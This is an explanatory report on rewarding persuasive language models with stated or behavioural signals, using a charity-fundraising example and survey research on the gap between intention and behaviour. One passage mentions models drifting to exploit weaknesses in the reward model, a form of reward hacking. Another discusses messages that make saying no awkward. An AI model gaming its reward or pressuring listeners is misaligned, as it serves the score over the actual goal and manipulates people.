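# Stated Intentions and Observed Behaviour as Reward Signals for Persuasive Language Models

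## What can a persuasive language model be rewarded for?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A persuasive language model is one that a developer has instructed or trained to change what people think or do, such as getting them to back a policy or buy a product. This training needs a reward, which is a number given to each text, with better texts getting higher numbers. The reward can come from a stated signal, which is what people say, such as how convincing they find a message or whether they intend to act on it, or from a behavioural signal, which is what they do, such as clicking, signing or paying. Economists call preferences inferred from such actions revealed preferences.

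Fundraising is a convenient example because a charity could collect nearly all of these signals from the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chatted with online participants about the charity Save the Children for a median of ten minutes. Afterwards, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers steered the model with written instructions and did not train it on the results. A developer who wanted to do so would first have to choose which result to reward.

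### From scores to a trained model

Rewarding a language model starts with a collection of texts and a judgement of each. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training models on human judgements, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

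Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the verdict for a given text. People are slow and expensive, and a reward model can score huge numbers of new texts that nobody has read. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual equation, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

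If A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that people prefer A. That chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to about 88% if it is two points higher. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it isn't an amount of money raised.

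Comparisons by paid judges are only one source of data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move, given the dialogue so far. At Meta, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, paired old advertisements that differed only in their text and counted the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the winner. They also tried predicting each advertisement's click-through rate directly, but that version was worse at ranking similar texts, which is what matters when choosing between them.

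Once a reward model exists, a developer can use it in several ways. The simplest is best-of-n selection, in which the developer generates n candidate replies, scores them all, and sends the top one. This doesn't change the underlying model. Hackenburg and colleagues did this at every turn of their political conversations, with 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another.

A developer can also fine-tune the model to imitate the best examples. In the version Lambert describes, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the developer trains it on the ones the reward model scores highest. The developer can also choose examples by their measured results. The political persuasion study fine-tuned models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, though this helped less than best-of-n selection.

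Reinforcement learning goes further. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as

maximise: average reward − τ × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the model may drift towards text that exploits weaknesses in the reward model without serving the real goal. Jiang and colleagues also had to penalise length because their model tended to write overly long advertisements.

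### What one conversation can yield

The same algorithms work whether the score is a judge's rating or a total of donations, but these scores differ considerably in price and speed. Lambert puts a single human judgement at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a judgement from an AI model at under one cent. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation costs about £2 for the listener's time. The table applies those prices to the charity chatbot.

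| Signal | Who supplies it | When it arrives | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | A judge, human or AI, who reads the message | Seconds from a model, longer from a person | Under $0.01 (AI); $1 to over $10 (human) |
| Attitude change | The listener, asked before and after | End of the conversation | About £2 of listener's time |
| Stated intention to give | The listener, in one question | End of the conversation | About £2 |
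| In-principle commitment | The listener, by agreeing to a next step | End of the conversation | About £2, plus setting up the step |
| Click on a donation link | The listener; the website logs it | Seconds | Very little, for a site that already has visitors |
| Gift of real money | The listener | Minutes in an experiment; unpredictable outside one | About £2, plus a £1 bonus |
| Gift still endorsed months later | The listener, if anyone can reach them | Months | A second payment, and the loss of people who don't reply |

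A rating is easy to collect partly because the judge is not the person the charity wants to persuade, so nobody has to change their mind or donate. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. Collecting enough data averages out the noise but not the bias.

Attitude change is at least measured in the person being persuaded. In their experiments on policy questions, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three 0–100 items before the conversation and the same three after it. But a listener can come to think better of Save the Children and still never donate. Stated intentions are closer to the behaviour of interest, but people can say they would give generously without spending anything. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot* (2024), a small study drawn from one university's research pool, 81.6% of participants said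 they would give the maximum of $10. With so many answers already at the maximum, a better message has little room to raise the average, so the measure is hardly useful for comparing messages.

An in-principle commitment falls between a stated intention and an observed behaviour. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, treated it as a separate outcome. In their public-policy test, they asked participants whether they would anonymously sign a petition, and then, as a monetary commitment, whether they would give up part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a civic non-profit. The participants didn't know that the researchers had invented the non-profit. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used a stricter test for petitions. They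 counted people who agreed to sign only if they then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and clicked the button. "Petition signing" can therefore mean agreeing to sign in one study and completing a signature in another.

Clicks are useful as a reward mainly because they are plentiful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that most advertising aims for conversion, usually a purchase, but that purchases are so rare that the conversion rate is much noisier than the click rate. They therefore use clicks as a proxy for purchases. A charity would face the same choice, since far more people will click "donate" than enter their card details.

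A gift of real money is nearly a direct measure of the behaviour a developer would want to reward. In the Save the Children experiment, however, people could give at most £1, from a bonus the researchers had only just promised them, so their gifts are weaker evidence of what they would give from a salary or by monthly direct debit. A gift also doesn't show whether the donor will be glad of it later. The researchers went back about four and a half months afterwards with a fresh £1 and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation on the new gift. This doesn't quite measure regret, because someone may stand by the first gift and feel they have done their share. Asking donors directly whether they stand by it would be a better test, but their answer would again be a stated signal. Waiting four and a half months for each round of feedback would also limit a developer to two or three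 rounds a year.

### Predicting people and ranking messages

Stated intentions are quick and cheap to collect, so it would be useful to know whether they can stand in for gifts. People tend to confuse two questions here: whether someone who says they will give goes on to give, and whether the message that produces the most stated intentions also produces the most gifts. Even if people do follow through on their intentions, the message that produces the most intentions may not produce the most gifts.

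Suppose a charity picks two random groups of 1,000 people and sends message A to one group and message B to the other.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Say they will give | 600 | 400 |
| Give, among those who said they would | 180 (30%) | 200 (50%) |
| Give, among the rest | 20 (5%) | 60 (10%) |
| Total who give | 200 | 260 |

In this example, stated intentions predict very well which individuals will give. Under either message, people who say they will give are at least five times as likely to give as people who say they won't. Yet message A leads more people to say they will give, and fewer to actually give, than message B. Perhaps A makes it awkward to say no, while B explains how to donate. A reward model fitted to intentions would score A higher, so best-of-n selection would pick A every time, and the charity would get 60 fewer donors per thousand people approached than it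 would with B.

Stated intentions can also rank messages correctly even when they predict individual behaviour poorly. If everybody exaggerates, and some people exaggerate wildly, intentions will be a poor guide to what any one person does. But if the exaggeration is about the same whichever message people hear, it cancels out when the messages are compared.

Training depends on the second question, because the optimiser selects texts, not listeners, but much of the evidence people cite concerns the first. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) makes this criticism of testing messages by asking people how persuasive they find them. Defenders of the practice point to positive correlations between individuals' ratings and how far the message affected those individuals. The essay argues that such correlations "do not – and cannot" show that the two measures rank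 messages alike. Weak correlations across individuals call for the same caution. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of charity chatbots, found that people's prior attitudes to charitable giving only weakly predicted how much they donated to the chatbot's fictional charity. This finding concerns differences between donors and doesn't show which chatbot script raises the most.

Direct evidence conflicts on whether measuring attitudes or intentions ranks persuasive messages in the same order as measuring behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of a persuasive chatbot and found essentially no correlation (r = 0.05) between a version's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation between messages, found that messages' relative effectiveness was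 very similar across attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

### What people would have done anyway

Some people would give to Save the Children regardless of what a chatbot said to them. Suppose that participants give an average of 50p of their £1 after talking to the chatbot, and that similar participants who never heard the appeal give an average of 30p. The chatbot has raised an extra 20p per participant. A developer who measures success by the full 50p credits the model with 30p that participants would have given anyway.

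The remedy is a randomised comparison, in which researchers assign people by chance to either the persuasive conversation or a control group that gets a neutral message or none. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, such as income or whether they saw news of a famine that morning. The difference in outcomes between the groups is the treatment effect. In the Save the Children experiment, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic and got the same chance to donate. People who talked to the persuasive model gave 21.3 percentage points (pp) more of the bonus than the control group, or about 21p each.

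How to interpret a measured effect depends on what the control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards with one-sided arguments, so their results measure the effect of a conversation with the model compared with reading those arguments. The same model would probably have shown a larger effect if the control group had been given a neutral chat instead.

A treatment effect can only be measured as an average over groups, because no one can both hear an appeal and not hear it, so the reward for a single conversation cannot be a measured treatment effect. The reward could instead be the change in a person's attitude from before the conversation to after it, but some of that change may come from being asked twice or from wanting to please the researcher, and measuring how much requires a control group.

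A developer can rank messages against each other without a neutral control group, provided that chance decides who hears which message. The people who would have given anyway are then equally common in both groups, so they cancel out of the comparison. Reward models fitted to pairs use only differences in any case. Random assignment is essential, though. If message A goes mostly to past donors and message B to strangers, A will look more persuasive even if it isn't. Jiang and colleagues kept the image, title and targeting the same within each pair of advertisements, which removes much of the problem. It may not remove all of it, because a delivery system can still show the two texts to different people within the same target audience.

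Fine-tuning on the best examples runs the same risk. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each, where choosing the five highest-scoring responses overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another. Similarly, a developer who keeps the conversations with the largest gifts will select generous listeners, whatever the chatbot said to them.

Ranking alone also can't show whether the winning message is better than no message, or than something much simpler. In Akbulut and colleagues' test about fictional health supplements, one version of the model was assigned a side to argue for but not instructed to use manipulative tactics. People who talked to it were less likely to grow firmer in a preference they already leaned towards than people who only read cards. Without that comparison group, every participant whose preference grew firmer would have looked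 like a success for the model.

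## How well do stated intentions predict what people do?

Psychologists, economists and market researchers have followed up with people for decades to see whether they did what they said they would. Most of this work predates chatbots and concerns behaviour such as buying cars and exercising, but it still gives developers some idea of how far they can rely on stated intentions.

### Forecasting purchases

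Market researchers typically ask people how likely they are to buy a product in the next few months, usually with five possible answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviews 60 years of research on such questions and concludes that the answers predict sales, but imperfectly. For example, someone who intends to replace their car may keep it after losing their job, and someone with no such plan may need a new one after a crash. In a 1989 study that Morwitz cites, 70 to 90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly used purchase intentions.

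*Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) measured how many of the people who say they will "definitely" buy a car go on to buy one. In July 1964, US Census Bureau interviewers asked a random sample of households about their plans to buy a car. They returned the following January to find out who had bought one.

| Answer in July 1964 | Bought a car within six months |
|---|---|
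| Definitely, within six months | 42% |
| Probably, within six months | 57% |
| Maybe, within six months | 50% |
| Definitely, probably or maybe, but only within twelve months | 35% |
| Don't know (about six months) | 27% |
| No | 11% |

The order of the top three rows means little because each group had at most 14 households. A car industry strike that autumn made new cars scarce, which probably stopped some people from carrying out their plans. Even so, about half of the households that planned to buy a car within six months bought one, compared with about a tenth of those with no plans.

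Because the "no" group was so large, its 300 households still made 32 of the 67 car purchases. Households with any kind of plan to buy within a year made only 25, or 37%.

Juster suspected that a "yes" or "no" to an intention question reflected a household's estimate of its probability of buying. One household might say "no" because it has a 1% chance of buying, and another because it has a 30% chance. A few days after the original survey, he therefore had most of the same households rate their chances on an eleven-point scale. Zero meant "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)", 5 meant "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)" and 10 meant "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)".

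The new question worked much better. Juster reports that every household that had answered "don't know" about its intentions could give a probability. The scale also separated less likely from more likely buyers within the "no" group. The 180 households that put their chances at zero over six, twelve and twenty-four months made 8 purchases (4%), while the other 120 made 24 (20%).

The share of variance explained measures how well the answers predict purchases. It is 0% if they don't help tell buyers from non-buyers and 100% if they separate them perfectly. The probability answers explained about 17% of the variance in car purchases, and the intention answers about 9%. Once Juster took a household's probability answer into account, its stated intention did not improve the prediction. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) cites later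 studies in New Zealand that also favoured Juster's scale.

The average household in this experiment gave itself a 12% chance of buying a car within six months, and 17% of households bought one. A smaller pilot study in Detroit had a similar result, with an average stated chance of 17% and a purchase rate of 22%. So people don't always overstate what they will do, though the next section describes several biases toward overstatement.

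A forecaster can correct for a bias in either direction if it stays the same from year to year. Suppose that in past surveys 50% of people who said "yes" bought a car, and 10% of people who said "no" did. The forecaster can apply those two rates to this year's answers. Armstrong and colleagues tested four ways of turning intentions into forecasts, using data on French car sales, American car sales in two different periods, and American wireless phone subscriptions. All four methods were more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past sales on every dataset, and averaging their forecasts gave errors about a third lower than extrapolation. However, an earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars found intentions of very little value for forecasting car and house sales.

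This kind of correction assumes that stated intentions will keep turning into action at the same rates. That is a fair assumption for next year's car market, but a riskier one for a persuasive chatbot, which might get more people to say "yes" while making each "yes" less likely to lead to action.

### When purchase intentions predict well

According to Armstrong and colleagues, intentions should be useful when the purchase is important, the person has a plan and can carry it out, and new information is unlikely to change the plan. The survey also has to reach whoever makes the decision, and that person has to answer correctly. Buying a car meets these conditions fairly well, but buying a chocolate bar doesn't, because hardly anybody plans it. For everyday goods, it makes more sense to ask people what they expect to do than what they intend to do, since they may know they will probably buy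 chocolate this month without planning to.

Predictions can be inaccurate even for expensive, durable items. Juster also asked about six household appliances, including fridges and washing machines. When people said they were certain to buy a particular appliance within a year, they had bought it within six months in only 3 of 13 cases. When they said there was no chance, they had bought it in 1.7% of cases. The answers clearly helped predict purchases, but they explained much less of the variance than they did for cars. Juster wasn't sure why, but one of his suggestions is that a household with an 80% chance of buying one of four appliances might answer "8 in 10" for each, when the right answer for each would be 2 in 10.

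Purchases of new products are even harder to predict, partly because forecasters have no past conversion rates for them and must borrow those of similar products. People also seem to follow through less on intentions to buy new products. Alexander (2008) ran three field studies comparing really new products with ones that only improved on something familiar. Consumers formed fewer long-term intentions to buy the really new products and acted on those intentions less often. The difference in follow-through grew with time after the survey. People who intended to buy the more familiar products were also more likely to have planned how they would do so.

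A longer wait generally gives people more time to change their minds or run out of money. But the question that best predicts a behaviour doesn't always cover the same period as the behaviour. In Juster's data, people's stated chance of buying a car within twelve months explained about 60% more of the variance in purchases over the next six months than their stated chance of buying one within six months did. He attributed this to people being too cautious about the near future. If someone says there is no chance of a new car within six months but a 30% chance within twelve, their true chance for the first six months seems to be above zero.

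Psychologists usually advise matching the question to the behaviour as closely as possible. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, distinguish the intention to get fit, which is a goal, from the intention to exercise at least five times a week, which is a behaviour researchers can check. Similarly, a charity that wants to predict donations should ask "Will you give £10 to Save the Children today?" rather than "Will you support children in need?"

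### What the correlations mean

Outside marketing, researchers usually report the correlation between how strongly people intend to do something and whether, or how much, they later do it. The correlation (r) is 0 if intentions don't predict behaviour at all and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, give an average of 0.53, from a 2002 review by Sheeran that combined ten meta-analyses, which together pooled the results of 422 studies. Psychologists consider this a large correlation, and intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, social norms or personality do.

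More recent estimates are a bit lower. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found an average correlation of 0.41. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so 0.53 corresponds to 28% and 0.41 to 17%. Conner and Norman report 18 to 23% from reviews of many behaviours.

Much of this research measures behaviour by asking people what they did, which makes intentions look more predictive than they are. Conner and Norman report that, across a range of behaviours, intentions and people's sense of control over the act together explained 31% of the variance in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% when researchers measured the behaviour objectively. For physical activity, the figure fell from 26% to 12%. Someone who wants to seem like a keen runner can overstate both their plans and their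 mileage, so that the two match. A charity's payment records don't rely on self-reports, so the lower figures are the better guide to how well intentions would predict actual gifts.

On the other hand, a modest correlation doesn't prove that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. Juster pointed out that even perfectly accurate probabilities can't explain all the variance in an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Suppose that half the people a charity approaches have a 30% chance of giving, half have a 70% chance, and everyone reports their chance correctly. Overall, 50% of them will give. The share of variance explained is

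variance of the chances / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2² / 0.25 = 16%

and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.4. These people have made no errors at all, yet their answers do no better than the intentions in the exercise studies.

Averages like these also don't show how many people fail to follow through. According to *Beyond the cross‐section*, a methods article on this field, some researchers measure the gap between intentions and behaviour as the variance that intentions leave unexplained, while others count the people who intend to act and don't. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013) used the second method in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, pooling ten studies with 3,899 participants. They sorted people by whether they intended to be as active as public health guidelines recommend and whether they then were. *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 survey of 1,670 students,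 sorted people in a similar way.

The table shows both sets of results next to an invented charity appeal, in which 40% of people say they will give. The bottom row is calculated from the shares above it.

| | Physical activity, ten studies | Physical activity, students | Invented charity appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend to act, and do | 42% | 43% | 18% |
| Intend to act, but don't | 36% | 24% | 22% |
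| Don't intend to act, but do | 2% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Don't intend to act, and don't | 21% | 25% | 58.5% |
| Share of intenders who don't act | 46% | 35% | 55% |
| Correlation | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

In the charity example, the correlation is as high as the average in Sheeran's review, even though only 45% of the people who say they will give do so. The correlation is high because almost nobody who says they won't give does (2.5%). A charity could use the answers to decide whom to contact again, but it would badly overestimate its donations if it budgeted for a gift from everyone who said they would give.

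The two columns on physical activity have almost the same correlation, yet 46% of intenders fall short in one and 35% in the other. A developer who knows only the correlation therefore can't work out how far to discount people's stated intentions. Some of the difference may come from the design of the student survey, which compared students' intentions with how active they said they already were.

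Other estimates of the share of intenders who don't act are close to half. Rhodes and de Bruijn themselves give 46% in their results and 48% in their summary. Jackson (2023), in *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity*, reports 47.6% from a newer meta-analysis. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites Sheeran's figure of about 47%.

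In the ten studies of physical activity, nearly all the mismatches were people who meant to exercise and didn't. With cars, nearly half of the purchases came from households that had said they didn't intend to buy one. The difference is probably because a broken-down car can force someone to buy another, whereas few people take up regular exercise without planning to. Donations could follow either pattern, since people rarely seek out a charity's website without meaning to give, but many who had no plans to give will do so when asked.

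### What happens when intentions change

All of these correlations compare people who already differ. Someone who intends to exercise may also live near a park or have friends who run, either of which could account for some of the exercise. A persuasive model tries to change people's intentions, so its developer needs to know how raising an intention affects behaviour.

The best-known answer comes from *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006), which gathered 47 experiments. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then compared what the two groups did. On average, the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36.

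The measure d expresses a treatment effect in units of how much people vary:

d = (treatment group's average − control group's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. If people's yearly gifts to charity have a standard deviation of £50, an appeal that raises the average gift by £18 has a d of 0.36. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.66 puts the average treated person above about 75% of the control group, and a d of 0.36 puts them above about 64%, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

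The effect on behaviour was a little over half the size of the effect on intentions. Each d is a difference in averages, measured against the spread of its own scale, so the same two values could come from a few people changing a lot or many people changing slightly. The ratio between them is therefore not the share of newly persuaded people who acted.

The observational and experimental figures measure different things, though people often cite this shrinkage as a sign that correlations exaggerate the power of intentions. Conner and Norman, for instance, describe the effects in experiments (r = 0.08 to 0.18) as considerably smaller than the correlations in observational studies (0.40 to 0.48). In the observational studies, r links a person's intention to their behaviour, but in the experiments it appears to link being in the treatment group to behaviour, so it is small whenever the treatment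 changed intentions only moderately. The upper experimental figure of 0.18 is equivalent to a d of about 0.36.

The change in behaviour is better compared with the change we would expect if the correlation between intentions and behaviour were entirely causal. With Sheeran's average correlation of 0.53, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should then raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments found a rise of 0.36. By this rough calculation, the effect on behaviour is smaller than the effect on intentions by about as much as we would expect from an imperfect correlation, and changing an intention does seem to change behaviour.

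The 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment can also affect behaviour in other ways than through intentions, for example by showing people how to do something. On the other hand, the selection of experiments could exaggerate the shrinkage. Webb and Sheeran included only treatments that had significantly raised intentions, which favours experiments that overestimated that effect by luck. Some reviews have also found much less change in behaviour. The lower figure that Conner and Norman report, 0.08, is equivalent to a d of about 0.16.

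For a developer, the main limitation is that 0.36 and 0.66 are averages. Webb and Sheeran found that the link between intention and behaviour varied with the kind of intervention and the methods of the study. A developer therefore can't calculate a message's effect on donations by multiplying its effect on intentions by 0.55.

### Which intentions people carry out

How long an intention lasts is one of the best predictors of whether a person will act on it. Conner and Norman report that, across seven studies of physical activity, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed the same over time and 0.27 among people whose intentions changed. In another study, intentions to eat healthily predicted what people ate over six years better if those intentions had held steady for six months. If a ten-minute chat with a persuasive model produces an intention,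 that intention is at most ten minutes old when the person reports it at the end of the chat. The developer could ask again a week later, but would lose much of the speed that makes stated intentions attractive.

According to Sheeran and Webb, people are more likely to act on intentions that come from their own beliefs about the outcome than on ones that come from social pressure. Intentions also predict behaviour better when people feel a moral obligation or expect to regret doing nothing. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, asking people about regret made their intentions a better predictor of their recorded visits to a sports centre. In similar work on cervical screening, this happened only when people were asked about regret before they were asked about their intentions, which suggests that people have to consider regret while they are forming their intentions.

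Telling others about an intention can make people less likely to act on it. Sheeran and Webb cite experiments in which this happened when someone else noticed an intention that served an identity people wanted, such as being a committed professional. The recognition seems to have partly satisfied their desire for that identity. A chatbot that congratulates a listener on deciding to become a donor might have the same effect, though the experiments didn't involve chatbots or donations.

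People also need to be able to do what they intend. Intentions predict behaviour less well when the act is difficult, and several studies find a weaker link among poorer people, perhaps because the same goal takes more of their time and money. Asking people how much control they have is only of limited help in predicting whether they will act on their intentions. Across 36 tests that Conner and Norman cite, the slope relating intention to behaviour was 0.56 for people who felt highly in control and 0.42 for people who didn't, but in an earlier meta-analysis only 9 of 19 studies found a significant difference. Sheeran and Webb suggest that people often underestimate how hard things are, so their sense of control is often wrong.

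In studies of physical activity, past behaviour strengthened the link between intention and behaviour in 4 of 14 tests and weakened it in 7. Some experience probably makes intentions more realistic and stable, because someone who has donated twice, for example, knows what they are committing to. With a great deal of experience, people probably act out of habit and no longer need to form an intention. Someone who puts a pound in the same collecting tin every Saturday will probably do it whatever they tell a researcher they intend.

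Some people forget what they intended to do. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young adults forgot an intended action after a delay of just five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Planning seems to help. In the meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues, people's plans for when and how to exercise, and for what to do if something got in the way, accounted for part of the link between intending to exercise and exercising. In *From Intention to Enactment*, students who were as active as they intended to be reported more planning and stronger habits than the other students. That survey measured everything at once, so it can't show whether planning made students active or active students found it easier to plan.

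Conner and Norman group several of these findings under the idea of intention strength. Strong intentions are stable and predict behaviour well, but they are harder for others to change. This is a problem for a developer who wants to reward a model for changing what people say they will do. The people whose answers are easiest to change are likely to be those with weak intentions, and their answers are the least reliable guide to what they will do.

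## Which biases separate what people say from what they do?

Some people don't do what they said they would because their intentions were weak or their circumstances changed. Others gave an answer that was already wrong at the time. Several biases produce such answers, and a developer comparing messages needs to know which of these biases a message can increase.

### Spending imaginary money

Someone asked how much they would pay for a coffee machine can name a figure without thinking about their bank balance. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. They often express it as a ratio. If people say they would pay £15 on average, and similar people actually pay £10, the ratio is 1.5.

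Estimates of this ratio vary widely. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies of private goods and services and found an average overstatement of 21%. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that also covered public goods, such as clean rivers, which benefit people whether or not they pay. The median ratio was 1.35, but a few very high ratios, up to 25, raised the mean to 2.60. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports that people overstate by a factor of two.

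In a typical study, people seem to overstate what they would pay by between a fifth and a third, and extreme cases account for much of the difference between that range and the higher averages. A charity should perhaps expect more than a fifth, since Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods. In 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons, however, people said they would pay less than they really did.

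The bias also depends on the product and on how researchers ask. They can ask directly what people would pay, or indirectly, by having people choose repeatedly between products with different features and prices and inferring what each person would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the indirect method overstates what people will pay by more than the direct one does, though many marketing academics prefer it because it resembles shopping. The table shows their predictions, where "specialty goods" are ones that people search hard for before buying.

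| | Direct question | Inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods | 9% too high | 19% too high |
| Specialty goods | 28% too high | 40% too high |
| Everyday goods, students only | 2% too low | 7% too high |

Murphy and colleagues reached nearly opposite conclusions, finding less bias when people made choices and more in student samples. Some of the disagreement may come from how they grouped the methods, since they counted simple yes-or-no questions as choices. They also point out that economists have no theory of what causes hypothetical bias, which makes it hard to say which results to trust.

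They were more confident that the bias grows with the amount. In their simplest model, a stated value of about $7 corresponds to a real value of about $4, and a stated value of about $27 to a real value of about $10. This may be because people can easily afford a small sum but would have to give up something else to pay a large one. The bias may also be specific to paying. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, ran a field experiment on how much money people would accept for giving up a container of honey, and found no significant difference between hypothetical and real answers.

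### Good impressions and careless answers

People also adjust their answers to look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. They overstate acts that others admire, such as giving to charity, and understate acts that others disapprove of. A demand effect occurs when a participant works out what the researcher hopes to hear and says it. Someone who has just spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot about Save the Children can easily tell that the researcher hopes for a yes to "Will you donate?" Both biases will usually inflate stated intentions to give.

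Either bias is hard to measure separately, because a polite "yes" looks the same as a sincere one on a questionnaire. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, estimated how often people overstate their intentions for any reason. In their survey of 2,000 households in 1988, 9.9% said they would buy a car within a year, and 5.0% did. In their model, each household has a true intention and some chance of settling on an answer regardless of that intention. The household then reports the higher of the true intention and that answer.

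Sun and Morwitz estimated that households had an average 4.8% chance of overstating their intention to buy a car. If so, only about 5.3% truly intended to buy one, and overstatement explains nearly all of the gap between total stated intentions and total purchases. But their model assumes that people never understate their intentions, and in Juster's car survey the average household underestimated its chance of buying.

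People overstated their plans to buy home computers, which were still a novelty, more than their plans to buy cars. Sun and Morwitz estimated that a household with no plan to buy a computer that year had a 13% chance of saying it planned to buy one in seven to twelve months. They suggest that computers were more socially desirable than cars. But they also found that better-educated people overstated less for both products, which fits careless answering at least as well as a wish to impress.

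Some careless respondents pick the first option that seems reasonable, some agree with any statement they are given, and some choose at random. The direction of the bias depends on the habit and the layout of the question. Picking the first reasonable option inflates stated intentions if "definitely will buy" is at the top of the list. Random answers inflate stated intentions for rare acts and deflate them for common ones.

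Suppose that 5% of households truly intend to buy a car, but a tenth of all households tick "yes" or "no" at random. The share that says "yes" will be

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

which is close to the 9.9% in the 1988 survey. A fairly small amount of carelessness could therefore produce the whole gap without anybody trying to impress the interviewer.

### Intentions that change after the survey

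People can answer a survey honestly and carefully and still act differently because circumstances change afterwards. Morwitz gives as examples a delayed product launch, disappointing quality ratings and a rise in interest rates. Changes in circumstances can raise or lower purchases. If a computer maker cuts its prices by 30% after a survey, it will probably sell to some people who had said they wouldn't buy.

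Sun and Morwitz found that households that bought a car or changed their housing after the survey were slightly less likely to buy a computer, presumably because they had less money left. Accounting for these changes improved the model's fit, but accounting for overstated answers improved it more. They had data on only two changes in circumstances, so they may well have missed much of the effect of such changes. Even with the available corrections, the estimated correlation between intentions and purchases was 0.74 for cars and 0.54 for computers.

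After someone tells a persuasive chatbot what they intend to do, the most predictable change in their situation is that the conversation ends. If they agreed to donate because the chatbot made the matter feel urgent, that feeling may pass before they make the payment.

### How asking changes behaviour

A survey can also change the behaviour it is meant to predict, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Across 116 tests, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.24, which puts the average person who was asked above about 59% of those who weren't. The effect was larger for behaviours that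 are easy or socially desirable.

Newer evidence points to a much smaller effect. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) pooled 43 randomised studies with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06. In the six studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the average was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04). In the other 37, it was 0.09. They also found evidence of publication bias, which occurs when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. In four studies of blood donation, probably the behaviour in their review most like giving money, the average was 0.05.

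The two reviews differ in the questions and behaviours they cover, so the true effect may be larger outside health. But the preregistered studies, which are the most trustworthy, suggest that asking people about an act makes them hardly any more likely to do it. Researchers disagree about why asking would change behaviour. It might bring existing attitudes to mind, or make people uncomfortable about falling short of their own standards, but Wood and colleagues found little support for either explanation.

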